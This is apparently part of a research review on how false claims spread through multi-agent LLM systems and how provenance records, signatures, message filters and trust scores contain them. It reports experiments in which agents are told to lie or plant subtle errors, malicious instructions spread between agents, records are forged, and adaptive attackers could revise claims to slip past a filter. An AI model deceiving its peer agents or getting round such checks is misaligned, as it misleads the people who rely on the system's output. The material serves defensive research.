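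*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors started much later in three research systems where a lead agent assembles the final report from other agents' work. It counted unsupported or badly cited sentences in the reports as errors. The lead agent introduced 84.7% of them in one system, 52.6% in another and 100% in the third. Checking the messages it received could not have stopped these errors. Many were only citation faults, but in the third system 95% of the errors were claims that the lead agent's input did not support.

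The two studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, so their results leave out early mistakes that an agent later corrected. Hirsch and colleagues worked backwards from the report and stopped at the first agent they reached that had made a mistake, so they could miss an earlier fault that led to the same sentence.

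In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows. They replaced an agent's instructions, removed some of its context or swapped its output for a faulty one. Faults in the last agent did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later agents often repaired them. Sherlock therefore checks the last agent first, then the first agent, then those with the most inputs, which in a star-shaped workflow would be the hub. For the same budget, this order gave better final accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

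The last agent ranks highest partly because no later agent can repair its mistakes. The ranking also measures only how much harm a fault does, so a developer would still need to know how often each agent makes one and how easily a verifier can catch it. Even so, these results make it hard to justify always checking the first handover and leaving the end of the chain unchecked.

Yu and colleagues choose where to check by measuring how much worse each agent's work is than in a reference run. They subtract the decline explained by the agent's inputs, then give retrieved documents to the agent with the largest remaining decline. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points while using 16% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The accuracy gain is relative to no retrieval, so it is unclear how much of it came from picking the right agent.

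### Chains that correct themselves

False claims do not always spread down a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The main runs had no planted errors and no separate verifier between agents. The researchers split each answer into atomic claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and a model's judgement. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

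The agents' handling of individual claims helps explain how both could fall. From one agent to the next, they corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as false as before and made 7.3% worse. They also deleted 11.4%, and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been correct. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score, but it also loses information if the claim was true.

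Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and Llama-3-70B third. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3's score was about 0.09 lower in last place than in first, a little over half of the original drop of 0.15.

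This can be consistent with Singh and Pawar's findings because the agents had different information and different jobs. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all earlier answers, on topics well covered in large models' training, so each agent could answer afresh. Singh and Pawar's analyst received a single message with a false figure from a company filing and had to calculate with it. The measures also differ, since an average over all claims can fall while one particular falsehood passes through intact. Even in Singh and Pawar's unchecked chain, 39% of the altered figures had disappeared by the end.

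For common knowledge, then, giving later agents the original question and the earlier answers may already remove many errors. The ridership figure is different because no agent could know it without the operator's records. The best time to check the figure against those records is before the analyst multiplies it by the fare, because only one number would need correcting. The final report still needs its own check, because the analyst could start from the correct 1,200 riders and get the revenue wrong.

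## What does recording the source of each claim achieve?

A provenance record keeps a claim and its source together as agents build on the claim, so even a late check in the bus-line chain could examine the ridership figure directly. In a test with small models, agents that received such records changed the claims much less often. But a false claim remains false when agents copy it accurately, and the record itself can be wrong, forged or missing.

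### One record after three handovers

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attach a support status, a source, evidence and a transmission history to each claim. With the author as a separate field, the ridership claim might reach the reviewing agent with this invented record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | 12,000 people ride the line each day |
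| Author | Research agent |
| Support status | Supported, according to the research agent |
| Source | Operator's ridership records, daily averages |
| Evidence | "Average daily riders: 1,200" |
| Transmission history | Research agent to analyst, analyst to writer, writer to reviewer; wording unchanged |

The reviewer could now spot the error without opening the operator's records, because the claim and the evidence disagree. This works only if the research agent copied the passage correctly. If it had misread the table and written 12,000 in both fields, the record would be complete and consistent, but the number would still be wrong.

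A record of a claim's source might establish who made the claim, what evidence they cited, whether that evidence supports the claim, and whether the record itself is authentic. Each of these requires a different kind of check.

The author of a claim is the easiest part of its provenance to establish, since the software that passes messages can log the sender. A developer then knows which agent to investigate, but very little about whether the claim is true. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested an early defense against malicious instructions that agents copy to one another. The defense put the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent could tell it from a user's request. This label alone cut the success rate of attacks by only 5%, but combining it with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions brought the rate down to 3%.

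The source field shows which document an agent cited, but an agent can cite a document it never used. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and distinguish links that software logs, links that a model or person infers afterwards, and links that agents declare themselves. They consider declared links the weakest, and these include citations written by agents.

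Even a real and relevant source may not support the claim, so a verifier has to test whether the source entails it. In the invented record, "supported" is only the research agent's opinion.

Existing systems rarely combine these functions. The survey by Wang and colleagues compares 28 systems and benchmarks. The five that mainly check whether claims are supported compare answers with retrieved documents, but don't follow claims from one agent to the next. AutoGen logs messages between agents but leaves other tools to check support. None of the descriptions Wang and colleagues reviewed shows that the logs are protected against later editing. The survey covers only part of the literature, so it may have missed systems that do more.

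### Does a record keep a claim from changing?

Cao and Dou took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and kept only those that Wikipedia had too little information to support or refute. Their percentages are consistent with 500 claims run three times each. Every claim passed through five agents, each of which had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although nothing was verified.

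Each same-model chain used one of five small open models. The mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. In the text-only runs, each agent read only the previous agent's summary. In the other runs, each agent also received the provenance fields and had to return them with the claim in JSON.

An entailment model then compared each output with the original claim in both directions. If the original were "The line carries 12,000 riders a day", the five classes would look like this:

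| Class | Output entails original? | Original entails output? | Invented output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | Each day, 12,000 people ride the line |
| Expanded | Yes | No | The line carries 12,000 riders a day, mostly commuters |
| Contracted | No | Yes | The line carries riders every day |
| Drifted or lost | No | No | Commuters like the line |
| Contradicted | Checked first | Checked first | The line carries 1,200 riders a day |

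An output counted as contradicted if the model assigned contradiction a probability of at least 0.65, and as entailed if it assigned entailment a probability of at least 0.30. These thresholds gave the best agreement with 145 human-reviewed labels.

After the fifth agent, the outputs fell into the classes as follows:

| Class | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with record |
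|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

The differences are large, but they measure how faithfully agents copy a claim, not whether it is true. An agent that passed on the false figure of 12,000 would get a perfect score, while one that corrected it to 1,200 would count as contradicting the original. No agent in the experiment was malicious, and none received new evidence. In terms of the epidemic model, the records stopped the claim from mutating, which doesn't mean they stopped it from spreading.

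It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the provenance. An agent asked to summarise a single sentence may add to it, whereas one filling in a field labelled "claim" may simply copy it. In the mixed chain with records, every output from the first three agents was equivalent to the original, and the measured change in meaning was zero to three decimal places, which suggests word-for-word copying. A fair control would use the same JSON form with only the claim in it. Cao and Dou did not run one, and they leave the contribution of each component to future work.

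The paper also does not report whether later agents saw the original wording. If the record contained it, an agent could undo an earlier change by copying the original. The results are weak evidence that agents did not see it. After Mistral, the fourth agent, 95.80% of claims were still equivalent to the originals, and after Granite, the next agent, 95.73% were, so there was no overall recovery. In the same-model chains, the share fell from 98.07% after the first agent to 96.95% after the last. The agents probably worked from the previous version, though they may have had the original and ignored it.

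The records were preserved less reliably than the claims. Cao and Dou counted a record as complete if the output was valid JSON containing a claim, and the status, source, evidence and history all matched what the agent had received. Qwen and Gemma returned complete records every time and Llama did so in 99.67% of cases, but Mistral did so in only 64.60%. The rate then rose to 99.93% for Granite. The test compares each output with the information supplied at that stage, so Granite's higher rate does not mean that it repaired the records. The stage rates imply that between 64.2% and 64.6% of the mixed chains had a complete record at all five stages. For the same-model chains, the share could be from 52% to 84%.

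These chains were also simpler than the bus-line team, whose analyst multiplies riders by the fare instead of only repeating a claim. The resulting 24,000 euros would need its own record, with links to both inputs. Such links form a lineage graph, which the filter in the next section uses to block claims. Singh and Pawar found that detection fell most when an analyst turned raw figures into calculations, so a record that preserved the raw figure should help a late verifier. Cao and Dou's experiment had no verifier, so it did not test this.

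### Counting sources instead of messages

Suppose the analyst, the writer and the reviewer all state that 12,000 people ride the line each day. Another agent might take this as three confirmations, although all three rely on one agent's reading of one table.

The difference can be large. Assume that a question has two equally likely answers and that each independent report is right with probability p. If k such reports agree, the odds that they are right are

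[p / (1 − p)]ᵏ to 1.

With p at 0.8, three independent reports give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. One report that two other agents repeat still gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. So k has to count separate origins rather than messages. The record has to identify each claim's source as well as its author, because two agents that read the same faulty table also share an origin.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied how a false report gains influence as honest agents repeat it. They gave groups of five agents 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each agent knew only some of the moves, but together they could work out where the object ended up. In the deceptive version, one agent that knew the final location gave a false account. The agents read one another's reports, discussed them for three rounds and voted.

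The researchers tested groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 in which one agent was either honest or lying. At least three of the other four agents chose the right place in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, and in 14.2% when one lied.

A faulty agent's claims can keep circulating after the agent is cut off. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the lying agent left before the discussion began. The other four reached the right majority in 93 of 120 runs when it left without giving any relevant information, but in only 37 when it first submitted its false report. In the final round of the runs with the false report, 273 honest agents still referred to it, and 197 of them accepted its conclusion.

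The false report also travelled further from its origin than the honest witness's testimony did. Yan and colleagues traced statements back to the original testimony. With the liar still present, agents that relied only on the false report were on average 2.66 steps from it by the last round, compared with 1.33 steps for agents that relied only on the honest witness. An agent several steps away may easily mistake a chain of repetitions for broad agreement, and Banerjee and Moghaddas's S-shaped adoption curve suggests that this could matter a great deal.

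However, discounting the repetitions would not have been enough to find the truth. In each story, only the liar and one honest witness knew that the object had reached its final place. Counting each origin once leaves one agent's word against the other's, which is a reason for doubt but not for choosing either side.

The behaviour of three added observers, which had no first-hand information, fits this. After they read the finished discussion, a majority of them chose the correct answer in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants, but a majority chose the liar's answer in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. When the observers joined the discussion, they returned to the original testimonies in the second round. Across the whole group, majorities for the liar's answer fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer.

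The instructions for the second round of discussion told agents to check whether their sources were independent, but this was also not enough. Yan and colleagues traced where the reports came from only for their own analysis, so it remains untested whether agents would do better with a reliable record of those origins.

In a third of the stories, the liar lied about provenance, claiming to have received a true but outdated report after the last move. A message system that logged the time of each report would expose this lie, but the groups recovered from it more often than from the others. An invented extra move did the most damage, and a log of messages could not have disproved it.

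### Forged, damaged and missing records

A malicious agent can name a source it never opened, put another agent's name on its own claim, or delete the label "not supported" before passing a claim on. Digital signatures prevent some of this. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If the research agent signed its record, the writing agent could not alter that record unnoticed or forge a new one in the research agent's name.

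But the research agent could sign the figure of 12,000 just as easily as 1,200. A signature also doesn't help if a later agent drops the record and presents the claim as its own. The receiver could refuse every claim that lacks a complete record, but Cao and Dou's results suggest that this would also block many claims that no attacker had altered. At the Mistral stage, such a rule would have blocked at least 31% of the outputs even though their meaning was intact. It would be safer for the software to attach and forward the record, so that the model writes only the claim.

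Current protocols mostly leave it to developers to record the source of each claim. Agent2Agent (A2A), originally from Google, is a standard for messages between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 of A2A has four objects: a card that describes an agent, a task, a message, and the product of the task. The message format in Google Cloud's documentation has fields for identifiers, the sender's role, content, free-form metadata and extensions. A developer could put a provenance record in the metadata, but no field is specifically for a source, evidence or a signature. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent's owner can sign its card, and other agents can check the signature with a published key. The signature covers the card but not the agent's messages.

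### Evidence that the agent cannot write

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a separate service, the signer, holds the keys and keeps the log. The agent cannot write to this log, and altering an old entry would change a fingerprint computed from all the entries. For example, an agent that has to run a program's tests does so through a trusted executor, which reports the result to the signer. When the agent later tells another agent that the tests passed, it attaches the log entry and a proof that the entry belongs to the log. The receiving software labels the claim proven, unproven or failed, and never labels it proven on the basis of the agent's own report alone.

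To test the protocol, Ghosh generated 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were lies, including invented events, altered records and old messages sent again. The table shows how many of the lies each method accepted.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Signature on the agent's card | 712 |
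| Sender's signature on each message, with a check for repeats | 682 |
| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment authorisations | 504 |
| The three preceding checks together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Signing each message caught only 30 lies, all of them repeats of old messages. Checking the log caught more, but let through lies that cited genuine records that did not match the claim. PCM improves on this with fixed rules for which record proves which claim. It rejected 626 of the lies and labelled another 76 unproven. The ten it accepted all cited real events that were out of date, such as a successful test run followed by a code change and a failed run. Of 83 honest messages, PCM accepted 69, labelled 12 unproven and rejected 2.

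Ghosh develops the software and also chose the types of lie. He modeled the competing methods from their specifications, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere. A sender that controls its own key can sign its own lies, which clearly explains the ranking and makes it easier to trust.

PCM moves that trust to the signer and the executor. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports a similar limit in experiments on protected actions, where proof checks rejected invalid proofs but compromised signers could still supply false claims that satisfied the rules.

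PCM also covers only four kinds of claim, all about events that a computer can log: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. For the bus line, PCM could prove that the research agent had connected to the operator's website. A verifier would still have to read the ridership records there to check whether they support the figure of 12,000.

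## What happens when source records and fact-checking are combined in one message filter?

A source record is only useful if some agent or program acts on it. Xie and colleagues, who developed the epidemic model of false claims, also built a filter between agents that records every claim passing through it and compares each new message with the claims it has already confirmed. In tests with planted falsehoods, 89% to 94% of runs produced a final output without the falsehood, depending on how much the filter verified. The main risk is that the filter treats whatever it has confirmed as true, so a false claim it confirmed by mistake would be hard to remove.

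### From message to labels

Xie and colleagues call the record a lineage graph. Each node is an atomic claim with its source and time, and each link shows that one claim supports or contradicts another. A node is either confirmed or unverified, and the filter compares new claims only with the confirmed ones. Some claims concern the outside world, such as a number or a citation. Others concern the task, such as a requirement or a decision that the agents have already taken. The filter treats both in the same way:

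1. Split the message into atomic claims.
2. Compare each claim with the confirmed claims. Label it green if they entail it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. Depending on the setting, send yellow claims to a verifier, which retrieves outside evidence and has a language model judge it. A claim that proves true turns green, one that proves false turns red, and an unresolved one stays yellow.
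4. If any claim is red, hold the message. Return the red claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite them, then process the new version.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, drop any claim that is still red.
6. Release the rest. Record green claims as confirmed and yellow ones as unverified, and tag the yellow ones as uncertain.

Suppose the research agent in the bus-line team writes to the analyst, "A ride costs two euros, the line costs 900 euros a day to run, and 12,000 people use it each day." Suppose also that the graph already contains two confirmed claims, one about fares and one about running costs.

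| Claim in the message | Confirmed claim in the graph | Label | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ride costs two euros | Every city bus charges two euros | Green | Releases it and records it as confirmed |
| The line costs 900 euros a day to run | The line costs 9,000 euros a day to run | Red | Returns it with the conflicting claim |
| 12,000 people use the line each day | None on ridership | Yellow | Depends on the setting |

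The research agent corrects 900 to 9,000 and resends the message, and the filter labels the new figure green. If the agent had kept sending 900, the filter would eventually have deleted that figure and released the other two claims. The ridership figure is also false, but nothing in the graph contradicts it.

### Speed, Balanced and Strict

The filter has three settings, which differ in how many yellow claims they verify. Speed verifies none, so the analyst would receive the 12,000 figure with a tag. Strict verifies all of them, so it would look for the operator's records, find 1,200 riders, and return the claim to the research agent.

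Balanced verifies yellow claims only when they come from hub agents, which collect, summarise or decide. It checks these agents because more of the system depends on what they write, as the claims planted in LangGraph showed. In a star-shaped team, checking the hub also largely covers the outer agents, because their claims can reach other outer agents only through the hub.

Balanced would suit the bus-line team less well because the team is a chain. The research agent is not a hub, so its ridership figure would reach the analyst unchecked. The filter would verify the writing agent's recommendation, but by then the figure might no longer appear in the text.

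### How well the filter contained planted claims

Xie and colleagues tested the filter in three frameworks with four agents each: MetaGPT (a chain), AutoGen (a mesh) and LangGraph (a star). The 60 tasks were data analysis on a downloaded file, maths problems with a calculator, and science questions with access to Wikipedia. In every run, the researchers injected one message containing a false claim, which they stated plainly, presented as a routine instruction that fitted the task, or presented as a security warning. They ran each combination of framework, task and presentation twice, for a total of 1,080 runs per defense.

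The researchers compared the filter with three other defenses: self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it; AGrail, a guardrail that looks for unsafe behaviour; and a control-flow guard, which checks whether work passes between agents along permitted routes.

In the table, infection control is the share of runs whose final output did not contain the planted claim. A safe completion is a run that also produced a usable result. AGrail and the control-flow guard have token ranges because their average token counts differed between the three kinds of task.

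| Defense | Infection control | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 0.32 | 0.32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 0.79 | 0.11 | 21,200–23,500 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 0.76 | 0.16 | 17,000–18,400 | 65 |
| Filter, Speed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, Balanced | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, Strict | 0.94 | 0.93 | 57,610 | 218 |

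The token figures seem to cover only successful runs, which makes self-reflection's token use look low because about two thirds of its runs failed. Its average over all runs was 13,212 tokens, almost the same as the figure for successful runs. If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, Speed uses the fewest tokens per usable result, at about 24,000, compared with 34,000 for Balanced, 40,000 for self-reflection and 62,000 for Strict.

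The averages also don't show how much the disguise mattered. Unprotected systems mostly ignored the plain message, which made up a third of the runs. The next table separates the two cases. Its row without a defense comes from a related test of the same three frameworks.

| Defense | Infection control, plain claim | Infection control, disguised claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | 2% |
| Self-reflection | 85% | 6% |
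| Speed | 97% | 86% |
| Balanced | 98% | 90% |
| Strict | 97% | 93% |

Self-reflection was therefore almost useless against the attacks that needed stopping, much as it was in the tests of ARGUS, but the filter worked against most of them.

All of these runs contained a planted falsehood, so the results don't show the filter's clean accuracy (accuracy with the defense on and no faulty agent). A safe completion can also be wrong, since an agent can avoid the planted claim but make a different mistake.

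### Why stopping the infection was not enough

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the planted claim out of about three quarters of the final outputs, but rarely left a usable result. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe AGrail, a guardrail for agents that operate computers. For example, it might check whether moving a file would overwrite another one. In their own tests, it allowed 96% of harmless actions.

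Xie and colleagues used it to screen messages instead, replacing any that it judged unsafe with a placeholder. In the bus-line example, a placeholder would remove the falsehood, but it would also remove the fare and the ridership. The analyst could not calculate the revenue, so the run would end without an answer.

The control-flow guard does not check whether a claim is true. It can reject a handover and try another route, which may prevent the claim from spreading by interrupting the work. That interruption probably explains why it produced few usable results. Neither tool was used for the job it was designed for, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they work elsewhere. The scores do show why infection control needs a second measure alongside it, because a defense that blocked every message would score 100%.

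### Which parts of the filter matter

To find out what each part contributed, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time from the Strict version.

| Version | Infection control | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2.2% | 7,365 | 41 |
| Filter without blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 | 86 |
| Filter without screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 | 52 |
| Filter without splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 | 78 |

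Without blocking, the filter still checked the claims but let them all through. This used nearly five times as many tokens as no defense and was hardly more effective. Singh and Pawar's end check had the same weakness, since it could report false figures but not remove them. Without splitting, the filter had to hold back whole messages, including their true claims.

The ablations also make it unclear how Speed contained 86% of the disguised claims without verifying anything. Speed can block a claim only if that claim contradicts one the filter has already confirmed. The uncertainty tags probably did little, since checking achieved little without blocking. More likely, the graph already included confirmed claims that contradicted the planted ones.

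The filter's performance would depend heavily on how Xie and colleagues set up the test. They built the tasks and the material for checking them together, and paired each science question with a single target fact. A team working on an unfamiliar problem would start with far fewer confirmed claims, so Speed mode would let many falsehoods through with only a tag.

In this test, the extra tokens Strict used for verification helped mainly with data analysis, where infection control rose from 83% with Speed to 99% with Strict. On maths problems it rose only from 93% to 94%. On science questions it fell from 93% to 89%, though that difference may be due to chance.

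### The weaker results in LangGraph

The filter worked less well in LangGraph than in the other two frameworks. These figures average over all tasks and attacks:

| Framework | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| LangGraph (star) | 76% | 86% | 85% |

Balanced did about as well as Strict in LangGraph, which fits the idea that checking the hub is enough in a star network. In AutoGen, where every agent reads the whole conversation, Balanced did no better than Speed.

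Some combinations of task and false claim in LangGraph had much worse results than the average. When the false claim looked like a routine instruction in a data-analysis task, Speed contained it in only 20% of runs. On science questions with a false security warning, containment fell as verification increased, from 82.5% for Speed to 52.5% for Balanced and 45% for Strict. Each figure comes from 40 runs, and the gap between Speed and Strict is unlikely to be due to chance.

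Xie and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the way each framework coordinates its agents. Another possible explanation is that the verifier sometimes accepted the false warning. Balanced and Strict would then have recorded it as confirmed and released it without a tag. This cannot happen under Speed, which never promotes a yellow claim.

### When a confirmed claim is wrong

The comparison in step 2 can also confirm a falsehood. Xie and colleagues used a small entailment model for this comparison and tested it on statements taken mostly from real agent logs. Four fifths of its green labels were correct, but this is a very rough estimate, because the reported percentages fit a set of 52 statements, of which the model labelled only five green. Among statements that should not have been labelled green, GPT-4o-mini labelled 20.5% green, compared with 2.3% for the small model.

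A single wrong confirmation could do lasting damage. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents write claims to a shared memory, then asked another agent a question it could answer only from that memory. When the memory held one false belief and no competing true one, the agent repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When the memory also held a true belief, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, although it sometimes gave both.

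This suggests a serious problem for the filter. It removes claims that contradict confirmed ones, so the outcome depends on which claim it confirms first. If it had wrongly confirmed 12,000 riders, it would label the correct figure of 1,200 red and return it for rewriting. If the sender kept insisting on 1,200, the filter would delete the figure, and the analyst would never learn that anyone disagreed. If the filter had confirmed 1,200 first, the same rule would have protected it.

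Order also had an effect in the shared-memory experiments, but for a different reason. The agents made different claims after reading a different memory. Under a policy that admitted every claim, swapping the order in which agents' claims arrived changed how many true or false beliefs entered the memory in six of ten pairs with Gemma and all ten with Llama, but in none with Qwen.

A stricter rule for confirming claims helps only if it can separate true claims from false ones. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a rule that required two sources, not counting near-identical copies. It admitted 12% to 31% of the false claims but only 5% to 13% of the true ones. A rule that accepted current, uncontradicted claims from authoritative source types did better, and the answering agent gave false answers in only 6% to 9% of cases. But when a reworded false claim was labelled as an official register document,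 that figure rose to 70%. A filter that relies on source labels therefore needs protection against false labels.

Even a correct confirmation can go out of date. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that returns to its team with an accurate travel plan after the others have changed the hotel. Similarly, if the bus fare rose to 2.50 euros, the filter could reject the new fare because it contradicts the old one. Always preferring the newer claim would not solve this, because an old requirement may still apply and a new claim may have no support. TRACE checks whether later events have undermined a stored claim. In one test, it kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected at least 98% of the invalid information.

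### Withdrawing a claim and everything built on it

The filter's procedure has no step for withdrawing a confirmed claim. An older method for doing this, the truth maintenance system, dates back to Doyle's work in 1979 and records the reasons for each belief (*PACMI*, 2026). When a reason fails, the system reconsiders every belief that depended on it. The lineage graph already has support links, so it could provide some of the information this method needs.

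*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that share a memory. If an agent withdraws a claim, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and marks actions that need undoing or are irreversible. For the bus line, withdrawing the ridership figure would also revoke the 24,000-euro revenue figure and set aside the draft report.

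In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no harmful irreversible action with any of the five models tested. On a broader set of 90 cases, it had the highest success rate with four models and roughly tied with the best alternative on GPT-5.5. Removing the step that follows links to derived claims lowered its success rate by about 11 percentage points.

These repairs work only if agents declare what they used. In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without naming its source and then acted on it. All nine methods, including MemTX, failed every one of these cases. In the shared-memory benchmark, Qwen agents were told to declare any stored belief that a claim relied on, but they declared none for the 78 claims they made in the main scenarios. If the analyst failed to link its revenue figure to the ridership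 figure, withdrawing the 12,000 would leave the 24,000 euros in place.

### Attackers that adapt

Xie and colleagues injected one message per run at a fixed point and excluded attackers that adapt to the system's responses. The filter shows senders which claims it rejected and why. An honest agent can use this feedback to correct a mistake, but an adaptive attacker could use it to revise a claim until the graph no longer contradicts it. The claim would then be yellow instead of red. Under Speed it would pass with a tag, and under Strict the outcome would depend on whether the verifier could find evidence against it.

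## Can agents learn from past performance whom to believe?

The message filter evaluates each claim by its content, so it treats an agent whose last ten claims were false the same as one whose last ten were true. A trust score takes that history into account. It matters most for claims that nobody can check at the time, such as a ridership figure for a line whose records are offline. In published tests, systems learned within a few questions which agents to believe, as long as they could tell which past answers were right and the reliable agents stayed reliable. When either condition failed, relying on past performance sometimes left a team worse off than ignoring it.

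### Credibility scores

In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), several agents answer the same question. Each agent has a credibility score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. The system combines the answers into one, a judge grades the result, and the system adjusts the scores before the next question.

One way to combine the answers is a weighted centroid. The system turns each answer into an embedding vᵢ and averages the embeddings, using the scores Cᵢ of the N agents as weights:

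x⁺ = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ vᵢ

It then returns the answer whose embedding is closest in direction to x⁺. The alternative is a coordinator, a trusted language model that reads all the answers and their scores, then writes the final answer itself. The coordinator is more flexible, but it isn't guaranteed to weigh the answers in proportion to their scores.

The judge gives the final answer a reward r between −1 and 1, which the system divides according to each agent's contribution kᵢ. If the agents work separately, the contribution can be a Shapley value, a standard way of sharing out a group's reward in game theory:

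kᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [R(S with i) − R(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, and R is the reward that a group's combined answer would earn. kᵢ is the average change in reward when agent i joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. For five agents, this calculation needs the rewards of 32 groups. If the agents talk to one another, each group would need its own discussion of the question, so GPT-4o mini instead reads the team's conversation and estimates each agent's share of the credit. The agents never see these estimates, so they cannot adapt to them.

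The published update rule, with a learning rate η, is

Cᵢ ← Cᵢ (1 + η kᵢ r)

However, the updates that Ebrahimi and colleagues show for two sample questions fit a different rule, with η at about 0.1:

Cᵢ ← Cᵢ [1 + η (kᵢ − 1/N) r]

An agent with even a tiny share of a success gains credibility under the published rule, but under the second rule it must have contributed more than an equal share.

Suppose agents A, B and C look up the ridership of a new bus line each round, and C is faulty. The example below uses the second rule with invented credit shares, and η is raised to 0.5 to make the changes visible. It also assumes that different answers have perpendicular embeddings, so the centroid picks the answer whose supporters have the highest total score.

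| Round | Agents with the right answer | Total score behind each answer | Result | Credit for A, B, C | New scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Right 1.00, wrong 0.50 | Right | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.44 |
| 2 | A | Right 0.53, wrong 0.97 | Wrong | 0, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.51, 0.38 |
| 3 | A | Right 0.62, wrong 0.51 and 0.38 | Right | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.45, 0.34 |

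In round 1, for example, C's score becomes 0.5 × [1 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.33)] = 0.44. In round 2, B accepts C's message and repeats its figure, and the two outvote A. In round 3, all three give different figures. Equal weights would produce a tie, but A's figure wins because A now has the highest score. B's and C's scores still total 0.79, so they would outvote A again if they agreed in a fourth round. With η at 0.1, the scores after three rounds would have moved only to 0.55, 0.49 and 0.46.

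Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors. In all but one reported comparison, the coordinator was more accurate with the scores than without them, usually by 5 to 25 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with Qwen2.5 agents rose from 65% to 75.5%. When the agents had no discussion, the scores helped the centroid less, raising its share of fully correct answers by 2 to 6 points on three maths sets.

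The scores also helped when four of the five agents were faulty. On multiple-choice maths and statistics questions, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four agents were faulty, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24%. But these questions have four options, so 31% is only about six points above the 25% expected from guessing.

The faulty agents were also not very persistent. They sometimes switched to the right answer after reading the honest agents' responses. Simple majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the team was supposed to be wrong, and came second on the multiple-choice questions. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to deceive might be harder to detect.

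### Judging peers by their past answers

An agent can also read its peers' earlier answers and decide for itself whom to trust. Models tend to neglect this history if they see it together with the current question. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models on the history and the question together, with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong. They then swapped the two peers' roles for the final question only. A model that relied on the history should have followed the peer that was now wrong. But in the tests where models could read the peers' reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%.

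Epistemic Context Learning therefore splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model reads only the history and either summarises each peer's reliability or names the most trustworthy one. In the second, it receives this assessment instead of the history, along with the current question and the peers' answers. Zhou and colleagues trained two small Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for naming the right peer and for answering correctly. They also tested larger models without extra training.

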